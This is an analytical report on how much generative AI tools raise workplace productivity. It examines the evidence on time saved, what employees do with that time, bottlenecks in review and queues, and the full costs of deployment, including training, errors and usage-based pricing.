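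Experts can do worse with an AI tool. At the American software firm, the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems after they got the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The pattern was stronger at Alibaba, where access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28 points. Customers of the top agents also became more likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that when top agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply.

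The direction of the Alibaba result is more convincing than its size. People with unusually bad ratings one month tend to improve the next, with or without AI. The average rating of the lowest fifth of agents with access rose by 0.80 points in total, but the estimated effect of AI is 0.81 points, which would mean that none of the rise was natural recovery.

Other studies found the opposite pattern. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. They also describe a field experiment that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Good judgement probably matters more for a business owner, who has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow,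 than for a support agent, who receives suggestions for a narrow job with known answers.

Beginners usually earn less than experts. When they also save the most time, multiplying a team's average time saving by its average hourly cost overstates the benefit.

Some of the benefit to beginners may last without the tool. When the support assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. Most of this improvement was among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. In an online experiment by Cruces and colleagues, 1,174 adults in Argentina solved a business problem with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between less and more educated participants. When everyone answered questions without it immediately afterward, those who had used it did no worse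 than the others, but this doesn't show whether people lose skill over months of use.

### How far do results from older tools apply today?

Most published effects were measured with tools from 2023 to 2025, and some of the best-known come from older ones. The customer-support study tested a GPT-3 assistant from 2020 and 2021, and the developer trials tested the 2022 and 2023 versions of Copilot. Recent papers often describe old tools as well. The Alibaba and online-retail papers are from 2026, but their experiments ended in February and June 2024.

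Current models make fewer mistakes and can do more kinds of work, so the same experiments would probably find larger gains per task today. The change is greatest in software development, where the trials tested a tool that suggested the next few lines, while current AI agents can write and test a whole feature on their own. The 26% gain was measured with the older tool, so as an estimate of agents' effect on output it is more likely to be too low than too high. The trials also provide little evidence about the cost of checking an agent's work, because developers using the older tool approved each suggestion as they typed.

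Other limits had little to do with the quality of the model and will change only if firms change their rules and routines. A better assistant at Alibaba still couldn't have offered refunds that company rules didn't allow, and a better summary of a meeting doesn't make the meeting shorter. The finding that beginners gain most may not last. If AI answers the easy questions by itself, human agents will be left with the hard ones, and a beginner with suggested replies may be less useful for those than an expert.

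The comparison group has also changed. In the early trials, people without the tool mostly worked without AI. Many employees now use a chatbot whether or not their employer pays for one, so a new licence adds only its advantage over the chatbot they already use. For the same reason, a retailer that already has a chatbot can't expect a better one to raise sales by another 16.3%. A current model might produce a larger total gain than earlier models and still give a lower return on the next purchase.

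## What do employees do with the time they save?

Business cases for AI usually assume a recapture rate of 50%. A survey in South Korea collected the data needed to check that rate, covering both how much time AI saves people and whether those same people produce more as a result.

### The Korean survey

Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week.

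Suh and Oh asked respondents to pick their main tasks from a list for their occupation and report how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took. They separately asked how much respondents now produced, counting the amount before they used AI as 100, so an answer of 120 meant a 20% rise. Doing the same work in less time and doing more work in the same time both make a worker more productive, but only the second gives the employer more output.

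Working time fell by an average of 3.8% among workers who had used AI in the previous week, although about half of them saved almost nothing. Across all workers, including non-users, it fell by 1.4%. There was almost no correlation between the time users saved and the change in their output (0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one). Adjusting for occupation, industry and personal background made no difference.

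Suh and Oh conclude that workers use the time they save mainly for leisure on the job. Many salaried employees have output targets that rarely change, so those who reach the target sooner have little reason to keep working. Users who saved more time also reported a bigger rise in job satisfaction, even when their output hadn't changed.

### How well does the leisure explanation hold up?

The survey's estimate of leisure is smaller than this conclusion suggests. Among users, AI raised the share of work time spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. In a 40-hour week that is about half an hour, while a 3.8% fall in working time is about an hour and a half, so leisure on the job accounts for roughly a third of the saving. People may have spent the rest on other tasks or gone home earlier, or their answers may be inconsistent.

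What the missing correlation means depends on how respondents understood the question about time. Suppose they reported how much less they actually worked, and an office has four AI users:

| Worker | Fall in working time | Output (100 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100 |
| B | 0% | 110 |
| C | 10% | 100 |
| D | 10% | 110 |

The correlation here is zero, even though average output is up 5%. Worker B used all of AI's help to do extra work and so reports no time saved. The average change in output would show whether Korean users as a group produced more, but Suh and Oh don't report it.

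Suppose instead that respondents reported how much faster they could do the same work. If they spent all the saved time doing more of that work, each extra 1% of time saved would come with about 1% more output. Suh and Oh's estimate is 0.00%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32% to 0.32%. Taken at face value, this interval rules out a recapture rate of 50%. But random errors in people's estimates of time saved pull the figure towards zero. If half the variation in reported savings is error, the upper limit doubles to 0.64%, and a rate of 50% is possible.

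The answers about output are puzzling too. Just over 36% of users said they produced less than before, but someone who took the saved time as leisure would have produced the same amount and answered 100. About 40% of those who reported producing less said they weren't yet used to AI, and the paper doesn't report the reason the others gave. AI may have slowed some of them down. In a newer survey by Epoch AI, roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Others may have misread the question. For example, a worker who used to write 100 pages and now leaves 30 of them to AI might answer 70. Suh and Oh expect output to rise as people gain experience, which is plausible, but they would need a second survey to test it.

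The output question also covers only the amount of work, so an analyst who spends a saved hour checking figures more carefully would still answer 100. The survey is therefore good evidence that people don't do much more of the same work, but weaker evidence that they waste the time.

### What workers elsewhere report

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Among chatbot users who reported saving time, 85% said they would spend it on other tasks, 29% on more of the same tasks, 7% on more breaks and 6% on more leisure.

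These are shares of people, not of hours, and respondents could choose several answers. Someone who would put ten minutes of a saved hour into other work counts toward the 85%. Respondents also reported what they expected to do if a chatbot saved them time, not what they had done, so the 85% is good evidence of intentions but weaker evidence of behaviour.

Both surveys could be right. A worker who moves an hour from writing reports to answering colleagues' questions has switched to another task, as most Danes expected to, but produces the same number of reports. The value of that hour to the employer depends on how much the second task is worth, which neither survey measured.

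Newer polls disagree about how employees use the time. In a Morning Consult poll for Zoom, 76% of workers said they saved at least half an hour a day, and most used it to step away from their screens, according to Allwork.Space's *Survey Shows AI Productivity Boom Is Turning Into A Break-Time Revival* (2026). In a 2025 survey by the staffing company Adecco, described by LHH, employees said they spent the time mainly on strategic thinking, quality checks and learning new skills. Zoom and Adecco both sell services to employers, and people may be more willing to admit taking a break in one survey than in another.

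ActivTrak, which sells workplace-monitoring software, analysed computer logs from 163,638 employees, so its data don't depend on what people admit. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Drives Workload Surge, Eroding Focus Time* reports that the workday became 2% shorter, or about ten minutes in an eight-hour day, while weekend work rose by more than 40%. AI users also had 23 fewer minutes of focused work a day. The weekend figure may be a large rise from a small base, and these are trends rather than experimental results, so AI may not have caused them. The logs also can't distinguish a coffee break from a conversation with a client.

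Some employees do more work than before. In a study at the University of California, Berkeley, described by Fortune (2026), workers took on a wider range of tasks and filled their natural breaks with prompting. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* cites several 2026 studies in which employers demanded more output from the same people, sometimes with longer hours and more burnout. If the extra work takes more time than AI saved, the recapture rate exceeds 100%, which the consultants' correction factors don't allow. The rate may later fall if exhausted employees slow down or leave.

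### Where does the 50% recapture rate come from?

The 50% figure was already in use in 2002. *How To Estimate Productivity* (Edmonston, 2002) reports advice from Tom Pisello, who ran a company that sold ROI software. He recommended cutting any forecast of time savings by at least 50%, to allow for employees who take more breaks, leave early or bid on eBay. This rule of thumb was not based on measurements, and it set 50% as the highest acceptable recapture rate, not a typical one.

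Five years later, Nucleus Research offered 50% as an average for managers who weren't sure. Forrester's *Measuring The Total Economic Impact Of Google Apps* (2010) applied the same 50% to email and shared documents. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Google Workspace With Gemini* (2026) applies it to AI, both to general users who save three hours a week and to users of a research tool who save ten, and again gives Forrester's standard method as the source. None of these documents cites a study of how employees use saved time.

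The surveys don't supply a better number, because each measures something slightly different:

| Evidence | Recapture rate it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Korean link between time and output | 0% to about 30%, or about 60% if half the variation in reported savings is error | Misses better work and new tasks |
| Korean estimate of leisure | Up to about 65% | Some of the remaining time may have been spent at home |
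| Danish survey | Above zero for most people who save time | Covers expectations, not hours |
| Reports of heavier workloads | Possibly over 100% | Don't compare extra work with time saved |

For office staff in general, the available evidence is consistent with almost none to nearly all of the saved time going back into work, and occasionally more. A rate of 50% is a reasonable placeholder because it is near the middle of that range, but no study supports it over 20% or 80%.

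The assumed recapture rate has a large effect on the forecast return. In Forrester's 2026 study, the time that general users save with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, is worth $76.1 million over three years at a recapture rate of 50%. The whole software suite costs $29.7 million, so the ROI from that benefit alone is 156%. It would be 310% at a recapture rate of 80%, and at 20% the firm would roughly break even. A buyer who trusts the three hours and Forrester's rate of $30 an hour can therefore be fairly confident of covering the cost, but not of the size of the return.

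### Why an employee might not mention saved time

The clerk in the earlier example used to need 40 hours a week to process 40 insurance claims and now needs only 32, which leaves eight hours free if the clerk doesn't tell the manager. If the clerk does, the manager will probably expect ten more claims a week for the same salary, and the firm may decide it needs fewer clerks.

A bonus can change that. Suppose each extra claim is worth $40 to the firm, which pays the clerk $15 of it. Ten extra claims a week earn the clerk $150 and leave the firm $250. But if the firm responds by raising the target from 40 claims to 50, the clerk has to do the extra work without the bonus. A clerk who expects this will hold back from the start, which economists call the ratchet effect. Promising not to raise the target for a year or two would help. The firm should also subtract the bonuses from its estimate,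 since in this example it keeps only 63% of the value of the extra work.

Supervision also affects what employees do with the time they save. A foreman can see when a production line speeds up, but a manager who receives a report on Friday can't easily tell whether it took two days or four. This may be why Nucleus Research gave its highest correction factors to supervised line workers and to sales staff on commission.

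Employees may also hide their use of AI, and therefore the time it saves them, because colleagues think less of them for it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed fewer AI recommendations when their evaluators could see how much they relied on AI, and they performed worse as a result. They had reason to worry, because when workers judged others, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found that knowledge workers regard removing the obvious signs of AI as a skill, partly because it protects their standing as experts.

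Many employees don't see this as hiding anything. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of interviews conducted by an AI system, workers could describe faster work as simple efficiency if what they delivered stayed the same. People who volunteer to discuss their AI use with an AI may not be typical, but the attitude fits the Korean results.

### Scattered minutes and whole days

Even a willing employee may struggle to use time that comes in small pieces. Saving five minutes on each of six emails a day frees half an hour, but few useful tasks fit into five minutes. Over a five-day week the savings add up to two and a half hours, which would be enough to visit a client or draft a report if they came in one block.

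Scattered time savings also make it hard to eliminate a whole job. To do so, the firm has to divide one person's work among colleagues in pieces that fit the gaps in their days, and some of that work will require skills they don't have.

Forrester said in its 2010 study that, to be cautious, it would count only larger blocks of time. But the study's tables include better spam filtering, which saves each affected employee about 45 seconds a day. Forrester counts half of that time as productive and values it at $211,000 a year across the firm.

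Time savings from AI may be less scattered than this. In the Korean survey, a single task accounted for about 70% of the time a typical user saved. A manager who knows which task it is can plan other work for that person.

Few employees seem to get that kind of direction. BCG (2026), a survey by Boston Consulting Group, found that 42% of white-collar staff below manager level who regularly use AI estimate that they save at least eight hours a week. It also found that 66% get little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and more than half say they don't put it into more strategic work. Work that isn't strategic, such as processing more invoices, can still be valuable. The eight hours may also be the sum of many short savings.

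### What the firm gains from leisure

Time that employees keep for themselves can still benefit the firm if it makes them less likely to leave, but the evidence that it makes them happier is modest. Among Korean workers with the same change in output, each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with a 0.039-point rise in job satisfaction on a scale from −5 to 5, or about 0.15 points for the average user. Only 20% of chatbot users in the Danish survey said AI had made them more satisfied with their jobs. In the BCG survey, AI users reported higher satisfaction, but 41% reported more mental strain.

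In its Microsoft Copilot study, Forrester (2025) puts the cost of replacing an employee at $23,895, or 30% of the employee's annual cost. It assumes that turnover falls by one percentage point by the third year. A firm with 1,000 users would then lose ten fewer people a year and save about $239,000. That is $20 per user per month, or two-thirds of the price of a $30 monthly licence.

The estimated saving depends on managers' impressions of why people stayed, and is hard for a firm to check. At a firm with 1,000 employees and 20% turnover, the number who leave typically varies by about 13 a year through chance alone, which is more than the ten departures that Forrester credits the software with preventing.

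## Why can faster tasks leave a firm's output unchanged?

Even when employees put all the time they save into useful work, the firm may not finish more of what it sells. An AI tool usually speeds up only some of the tasks in a job, and most products need several people to do their jobs one after another.

### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose a task takes up a share *s* of a job, and a tool makes that task *k* times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes

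(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*.

The first term is the time spent on the rest of the job, which doesn't change. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it is sped up.

A developer who spends 30% of the week coding, and codes twice as fast with AI, needs 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.85 of the old time to do the same work. That saves 15%, or six hours in a 40-hour week. An analyst who takes "twice as fast" to mean a 50% saving on the whole job overstates the saving more than threefold.

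| Speed of coding with AI | Time saved on coding | Time saved on the job | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 4 times | 75% | 22.5% | 29% |
| 10 times | 90% | 27% | 37% |
| Instant | 100% | 30% | 43% |

However good the tool gets at coding, it can't save more than 30% of this job unless it also helps with other tasks. Many tools do. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on technical staff at the software company JetBrains, who evaluated the coding agents they had used that week. In 89% of the evaluations, they had used the agent for something besides writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. If AI also cuts a fifth of the time spent on planning, which takes up 20% of the developer's week, it saves another 4% of the job.

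AI seems to change work with other people less. Frequent AI users told the polling company Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

The share *s* has to describe the job as it was before the tool arrived. Once coding takes half as long, it drops from 30% of the job's time to about 18%. An analyst who applies the 50% saving to that 18% estimates that the whole job takes 9% less time, instead of 15%.

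### When one step limits the rest

In a hypothetical software team of four, three developers draft code changes, which takes six hours per change, and a senior engineer reviews them, which takes two. In a 40-hour week, the developers draft 20 changes and the engineer reviews all 20, so the team finishes 20.

Suppose AI cuts the time developers need to draft a change from six hours to three, so they produce 40 drafts a week instead of 20. If one engineer reviews every draft and can review only 20 a week, the team still finishes 20 changes a week, and the review queue grows by 20. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, enough to keep the engineer busy for another ten weeks.

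The developers could truthfully report that they draft twice as fast. If their time costs $50 an hour, the standard method values the 60 hours they save on 20 drafts at $3,000 a week. But the firm finishes no more software, because review is now the bottleneck. If a finished change is worth $400 and takes two hours to review, an extra hour of review is worth $200 to the firm, while an extra hour of drafting is worth nothing.

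A firm with a bottleneck can still cut its spending. The engineer needs only 20 drafts a week, which now take 60 hours, so the firm could move one developer to another project without losing any output. It would save money if that developer replaced a contractor there.

### What software teams report

Agarwal and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that developers save more changes and get more of them accepted into the shared code after they adopt AI, but that these gains shrink before release. A bottleneck in review or testing would produce this pattern, as would many smaller or less useful changes. Some companies that sell software analytics also report more bugs, but they disclose only part of their methods.

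*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people about reviewing AI-written code. Most of the 239 respondents said the number of submissions had risen, and 60.7% described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, including 25.9% who called it a major one. This is probably a bigger problem for projects that accept code from strangers than for firms, where senders have to keep working with their reviewers.

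AI-written code can also take longer to review. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that reviewing code with subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch would have. If each review in the four-person team took three hours instead of two, the engineer would finish only 13 a week. The team's output would fall by a third even though drafting was twice as fast.

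### How waiting times can rise while tasks get faster

Queues also form when a team has enough time for all its work, because tasks arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to AI-assisted work. If tasks arrive at random and wait for one team's attention, then

average wait = [*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²) ÷ 2] × average time per task.

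Here *ρ* is the share of the team's time that the incoming work takes up, and *c*² measures how much the time per task varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). The first bracket is 4 when the team is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the wait grows without limit.

Variation in task time matters because one very long task delays every task behind it. Suppose a team receives a task every two hours on average, and each takes exactly an hour by hand. The average wait is 30 minutes. With AI, the team spends 24 minutes checking each draft, but they miss an error in one draft in 20, and it takes eight hours to repair. The average time per task falls by 20%, from 60 minutes to 48, but the average wait roughly triples, from 30 minutes to 92. A firm that tracks only the time per task will record the saving and miss the longer wait for customers.

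AI can shorten the wait for a team that is close to overload. If the same tasks arrive every 63 minutes, a team without AI is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is 9.5 hours. AI cuts the average wait to 7.3 hours because the lower average time per task outweighs the occasional long repair. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can help a team that already has too much work keep up only if checking plus expected repairs takes less time than doing the task by hand, and enough of the tasks go through AI.

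The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. These are mathematical results, and the size of the effects in real offices depends on error rates and repair times that few firms record.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Research follows a similar sequence, since scientists have to propose a hypothesis before they can test it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

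Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist who predicts what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Automated labs exist, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment.

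A growing backlog can have some value. A lab that can run ten experiments a year may learn more if it chooses them from 40 hypotheses instead of 12, provided the lab can tell which ones are promising. But Codreanu and colleagues also found a tendency towards safer questions.

Checking AI output also takes up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five.

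Google sells AI, and the scientists came from online panels that may include too many frequent AI users, so the seven-hour figure could be too high. The survey also had no comparison group, and a lab whose funding fell would build up a backlog with or without AI.

OpenAI's data suggest that scientists use AI mostly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

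### Work passed on to colleagues

If an employee saves an hour by having AI write a report, but five colleagues each need an extra 15 minutes to make sense of it, the firm loses 15 minutes overall. A survey of AI users would still record an hour saved. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient in this way.

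*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of workslop, its name for AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help to complete the task. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers with Stanford's Social Media Lab. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated spending just under two hours on each instance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

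The estimates of $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 don't match. If every employee lost $186 a month to workslop, the company would lose $22.3 million a year. The $9 million is right only if the $186 applies just to employees who received workslop. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* gives their share as 41%, which makes the average over all employees about $76 a month.

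Even $76 probably far overstates the cost of AI, because people also sent each other bad reports before chatbots existed. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, criticises the survey for having no counterfactual and for asking about bad AI work but not good AI work. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced what they received.

Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that each instance takes about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes instead of the full 116 cuts the cost to roughly $13 per employee per month, or $1.6 million a year for the company of 10,000. The true figure is higher if AI also leads people to send more bad work, which seems likely when AI can produce a ten-page report in a minute. For comparison, Forrester credits each Copilot user with time savings worth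 $171 a month.

### Hours spent directing and checking AI

Glean, which sells AI software that searches a company's documents, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers with computer-based jobs in the US, UK and Australia. The workers reported that AI saves them 11 hours a week, but also that they spend 6.4 hours a week making it usable, which Glean calls "botsitting" (*Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week*, 2026). Of that time, 2.3 hours go to giving AI context, 2.2 to supervising it and 1.7 to debugging its mistakes (Glean, *The hidden work of making AI usable*). Glean concludes that AI needs better access to company information, which its own software provides.

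Subtracting 6.4 hours from 11 leaves 4.6, but this may subtract the same time twice. The 6.4 hours are 37% of the time people spend with AI, so the total is about 17 hours a week. If the 11 hours didn't account for any of that time, people would be spending 17 hours to save 11. So either the 11 hours already account for some of it or the answers are inconsistent. The Real-Time Population Survey avoids this problem because its question covers the whole week's work, so only time lost by colleagues still has to be subtracted.

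In BCG's survey of 11,749 workers, nearly half said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. They may still be saving time. Someone who spends two hours directing an AI agent through a task that used to take eight has saved six hours. The firm's saving depends on the total time the task takes, including time spent correcting the AI's work.

### Twenty small savings and one whole job

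If 20 people each save 5% of a 40-hour week, the savings add up to one full-time job, but each person still has 38 hours of work. To cut a job, the firm would have to share one person's 38 hours among the other 19. That is easy if all 20 take insurance claims from the same queue, but much harder if one of them is the only payroll specialist.

Small teams need larger savings per person to free a whole job. In a team of *n* people, each has to save 1/*n* of their time, which is 5% for 20 people, 12.5% for eight and 25% for four.

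A 5% time saving can let a team of eight do without one person if the team already has enough spare time. Suppose a firm has many such teams, whose spare time ranges evenly from none to almost one full job. The saving frees another 0.4 of a job in each team. That is enough for 40% of the teams to do without someone, while the rest can't reduce their payroll. The average saving is still 0.4 of a job per team, the same as if every team could cut a fraction of a job. A large firm can therefore save about as much as the simple calculation predicts, but only if managers notice which teams can spare a person and act on it.

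### Collecting the saving without layoffs

Attrition is often the easiest way to turn time savings into lower payroll costs. With 20% turnover, a group of 20 loses about four people a year, so the first vacancy comes after three months on average. If the job costs $103,200 a year in pay and benefits, leaving it unfilled saves about $77,000 in the first year and the full amount each year after that. The firm may have to move people around first, because the person who leaves won't necessarily be the one whose work is easiest to share.

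A growing firm can use the time saved to hire more slowly. If its workload rises by 5%, a team of 20 would normally need a 21st person. With a time saving of 5%, the larger workload needs 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 people, so the existing team can handle it. The firm should count this as a saving only if it would otherwise have made the hire, for example because the position was already in its budget.

Pooling work helps when each team's saving is too small to use. Suppose five teams of eight, with no slack, each save 0.4 of a job. None of them can spare anyone, but if all 40 people share one queue of work, the firm can spare two. Pooling suits invoices and routine customer questions better than work that depends on knowing a particular client. People also need time to learn one another's tasks.

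### Redesigning the process

The four-person software team can increase its output by moving hours from drafting to review, if the developers can review one another's code.

| How the team works | Hours drafting | Hours reviewing | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| With AI, same roles | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| With AI, one developer moves to review | 80 | 80 | 27 |
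| With AI, everyone does both as needed | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| The same, but reviews take three hours | 80 | 80 | 27 |

The 32 changes are a 60% productivity gain, which matches the task-to-job formula. Drafting used to take 75% of the team's hours and now takes half as long, so each change needs 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.625 of the old time. The formula holds only if the team can use the freed hours wherever they are needed. The team with fixed roles can't, so its gain is zero.

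The team could also shorten each review. Developers could test their code and explain it before handing it over, and AI could do the routine checks so the engineer can focus on the riskiest changes. If reviewers work less carefully when the queue is long, as Bartolucci and Vivo predict, the team should decide in advance which changes always get a full review.

Companies that report large gains from AI are more likely to have made changes like these. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) describes a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 6% of organisations attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, up from 55% a year earlier. But McKinsey sells advice on redesign, the respondents estimated AI's share of profit themselves, and well-run companies may be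 better at both redesigning work and making money.

Redesigning work can lower output at first. In the software team, the senior engineer is the obvious person to teach the developers how to review, but the team finishes one fewer change that week for every two hours spent teaching.

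## What does the AI cost beyond the licence?

The cost of an AI tool includes staff time that the vendor doesn't bill for, such as the hours a senior engineer spends teaching colleagues to review code. For Forrester's hypothetical firm, comparing the value of saved time with the licence price alone leaves out about two-thirds of the cost of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Forrester's cost lines

Forrester groups the firm's costs into three lines:

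| Cost over three years | Present value ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 5.7 | 33.7% |
| Implementation and management | 4.4 | 25.8% |
| Staff training and discovery | 6.9 | 40.5% |

Implementation initially takes ten IT staff at $135,000 each and $350,000 of outside services, then five IT staff and $250,000 of services a year. The staff connect Copilot to the firm's systems, run a helpdesk and prepare the firm's data, which includes correcting who has permission to open which files. Without those corrections, an assistant that searches company documents can bring up a salary list that someone left open to everyone.

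The training cost is the value of the users' own time. Each new user spends ten hours in formal training, and every user spends six hours a year finding out what the tool can do. At $38 an hour, those 16 hours cost $608 in a user's first year, compared with $360 for the licence.

Over the three years, the firm spends $20.6 million before discounting and gets 19,000 user-years of Copilot for it. That is about $91 per user per month, three times the licence price. At $38 an hour and a recapture rate of 50%, a user has to save nearly five hours a month to cover the full cost, before counting any other benefit. Covering the licence alone takes 1.6 hours.

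Smaller firms may pay more per user. In Forrester's figures, implementation costs stay at about $1 million a year as the number of users grows from 3,000 to 10,000, so the cost per user falls from $339 to $102. A company with 300 users still has to connect the same kinds of systems.

Forrester's cost estimate includes formal training only for additional users, but Forrester also assumes that about 20% of users leave each year and that the firm replaces them. Training each replacement for ten hours would add about $1.2 million to the costs and cut the ROI from 116% to just over 100%, unless the replacements already knew Copilot.

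Another of Forrester's choices makes the return look worse. It values an hour of training at the full $38 but a saved hour at half that. If employees waste half of the time they save, they presumably have some slack that could absorb part of the training. Valuing training time at 50% as well would raise the ROI to about 170%.

### Costs the table leaves out

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, tells companies to count integration, cybersecurity, governance, process change and training, according to Neely (2026), in *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*. A fuller list also shows what makes each cost grow:

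| Cost | What makes it grow | In Forrester's table? |
|---|---|---|
| Seats (licences) | Number of people with access | Yes |
| Usage charges | Amount of work given to the AI | No |
| Integration and data preparation | Number of systems and files connected | Yes, under implementation |
| Security and legal review | New tools, new data and new permissions | No separate line |
| Training time | New users and new features | Yes |
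| Support | Number of users and system changes | Yes, under implementation |
| Errors | Amount of work, error rate and cost per error | No |

Forrester did its interviews when customers had only just begun to try AI agents. It left the possible benefits of agents out of its main calculation, and its cost table has no usage charges for them. A firm that includes the benefits of agents in its estimate has to include their usage charges too.

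Errors are the hardest cost to estimate because the rare ones can matter most. Suppose an agent answers 10,000 customer emails a month. One reply in 100 contains a mistake that costs $20 to put right, and one in 10,000 makes a promise that costs the firm $15,000. The expected monthly cost is

100 × $20 + 1 × $15,000 = $17,000,

or $1.70 per email. A pilot with 500 emails has a 95% chance of containing none of the expensive mistakes, so it would suggest a cost of about 20 cents. People make mistakes as well, and only the additional errors are a cost of the AI. If staff used to make the $15,000 mistake half as often, the agent is responsible for $7,500 of it.

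Few firms have error rates of this kind, and the available surveys don't supply them. In EY (2025), nearly 98% of 100 UK respondents said their companies had lost money through unmanaged AI risks, with an average loss of $3.9 million. The Star's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) gives a worldwide total of $4.4 billion for 975 executives' companies, all with sales above $1 billion. The average is about $4.5 million per company, or less than half a percent of sales. These are executives' estimates, EY sells advice on managing such risks, and a large company's loss may come from any of its AI systems. The figures justify including errors in a cost estimate, though they are a poor guide to how much one assistant's errors will cost.

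The ROI also depends on whether the analyst adds the cost of errors to the costs or subtracts it from the benefits. With benefits of $200,000, other costs of $100,000 and errors of $50,000, the net gain is $50,000 either way, but the ROI is 33% if errors count as a cost and 50% if they reduce the benefit. A firm comparing two tools should treat errors the same way for both. It should also subtract the time staff spend checking output from the hours saved, and not count that time again as a cost.

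### Paying by the seat

Vendors usually charge a fixed monthly price per user for the assistants that staff use directly, as Shrini (2026) explains in *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver*. The bill is easy to predict and does not rise with use. The main waste is unused seats. If a company buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month each and 400 people use them, it pays $75 a month for each actual user and $216,000 a year for the 600 unused seats.

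Forrester's hypothetical firm has no unused licences, because every licence holder counts as a user. Among the 66 firms in the Copilot trial, use ranged from 75% of weeks at the most active firm to 6.3% at the least active. At $30 a month per seat, each week of use would cost about $9 at the most active firm and $110 at the least active.

A firm on a yearly contract may have to wait until renewal to cancel idle seats. Light users' seats are harder to decide on, because someone who opens the tool twice a month to summarise a long contract may save more than the 1.6 hours needed to cover the seat's price.

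### Paying by use

Firms usually pay by use when AI does work inside a business process, such as reviewing contracts in bulk or answering customers' emails. The vendor charges by the task, by the conversation, or by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

Agents can use a surprising number of tokens because the model may reread the whole record of a task at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record. Over 10 steps, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens. Over 20 steps, it reads 420,000, nearly four times as many. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but a long task can still cost many times as much as a short one.

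This makes a pilot's bill easy to misread. If an agent reviews 300 contracts in a trial at $2 each, the firm pays $600. Reviewing all 40,000 of the firm's contracts at that rate would cost $80,000, and more if the trial contracts were shorter than average.

### Bills that outran their budgets

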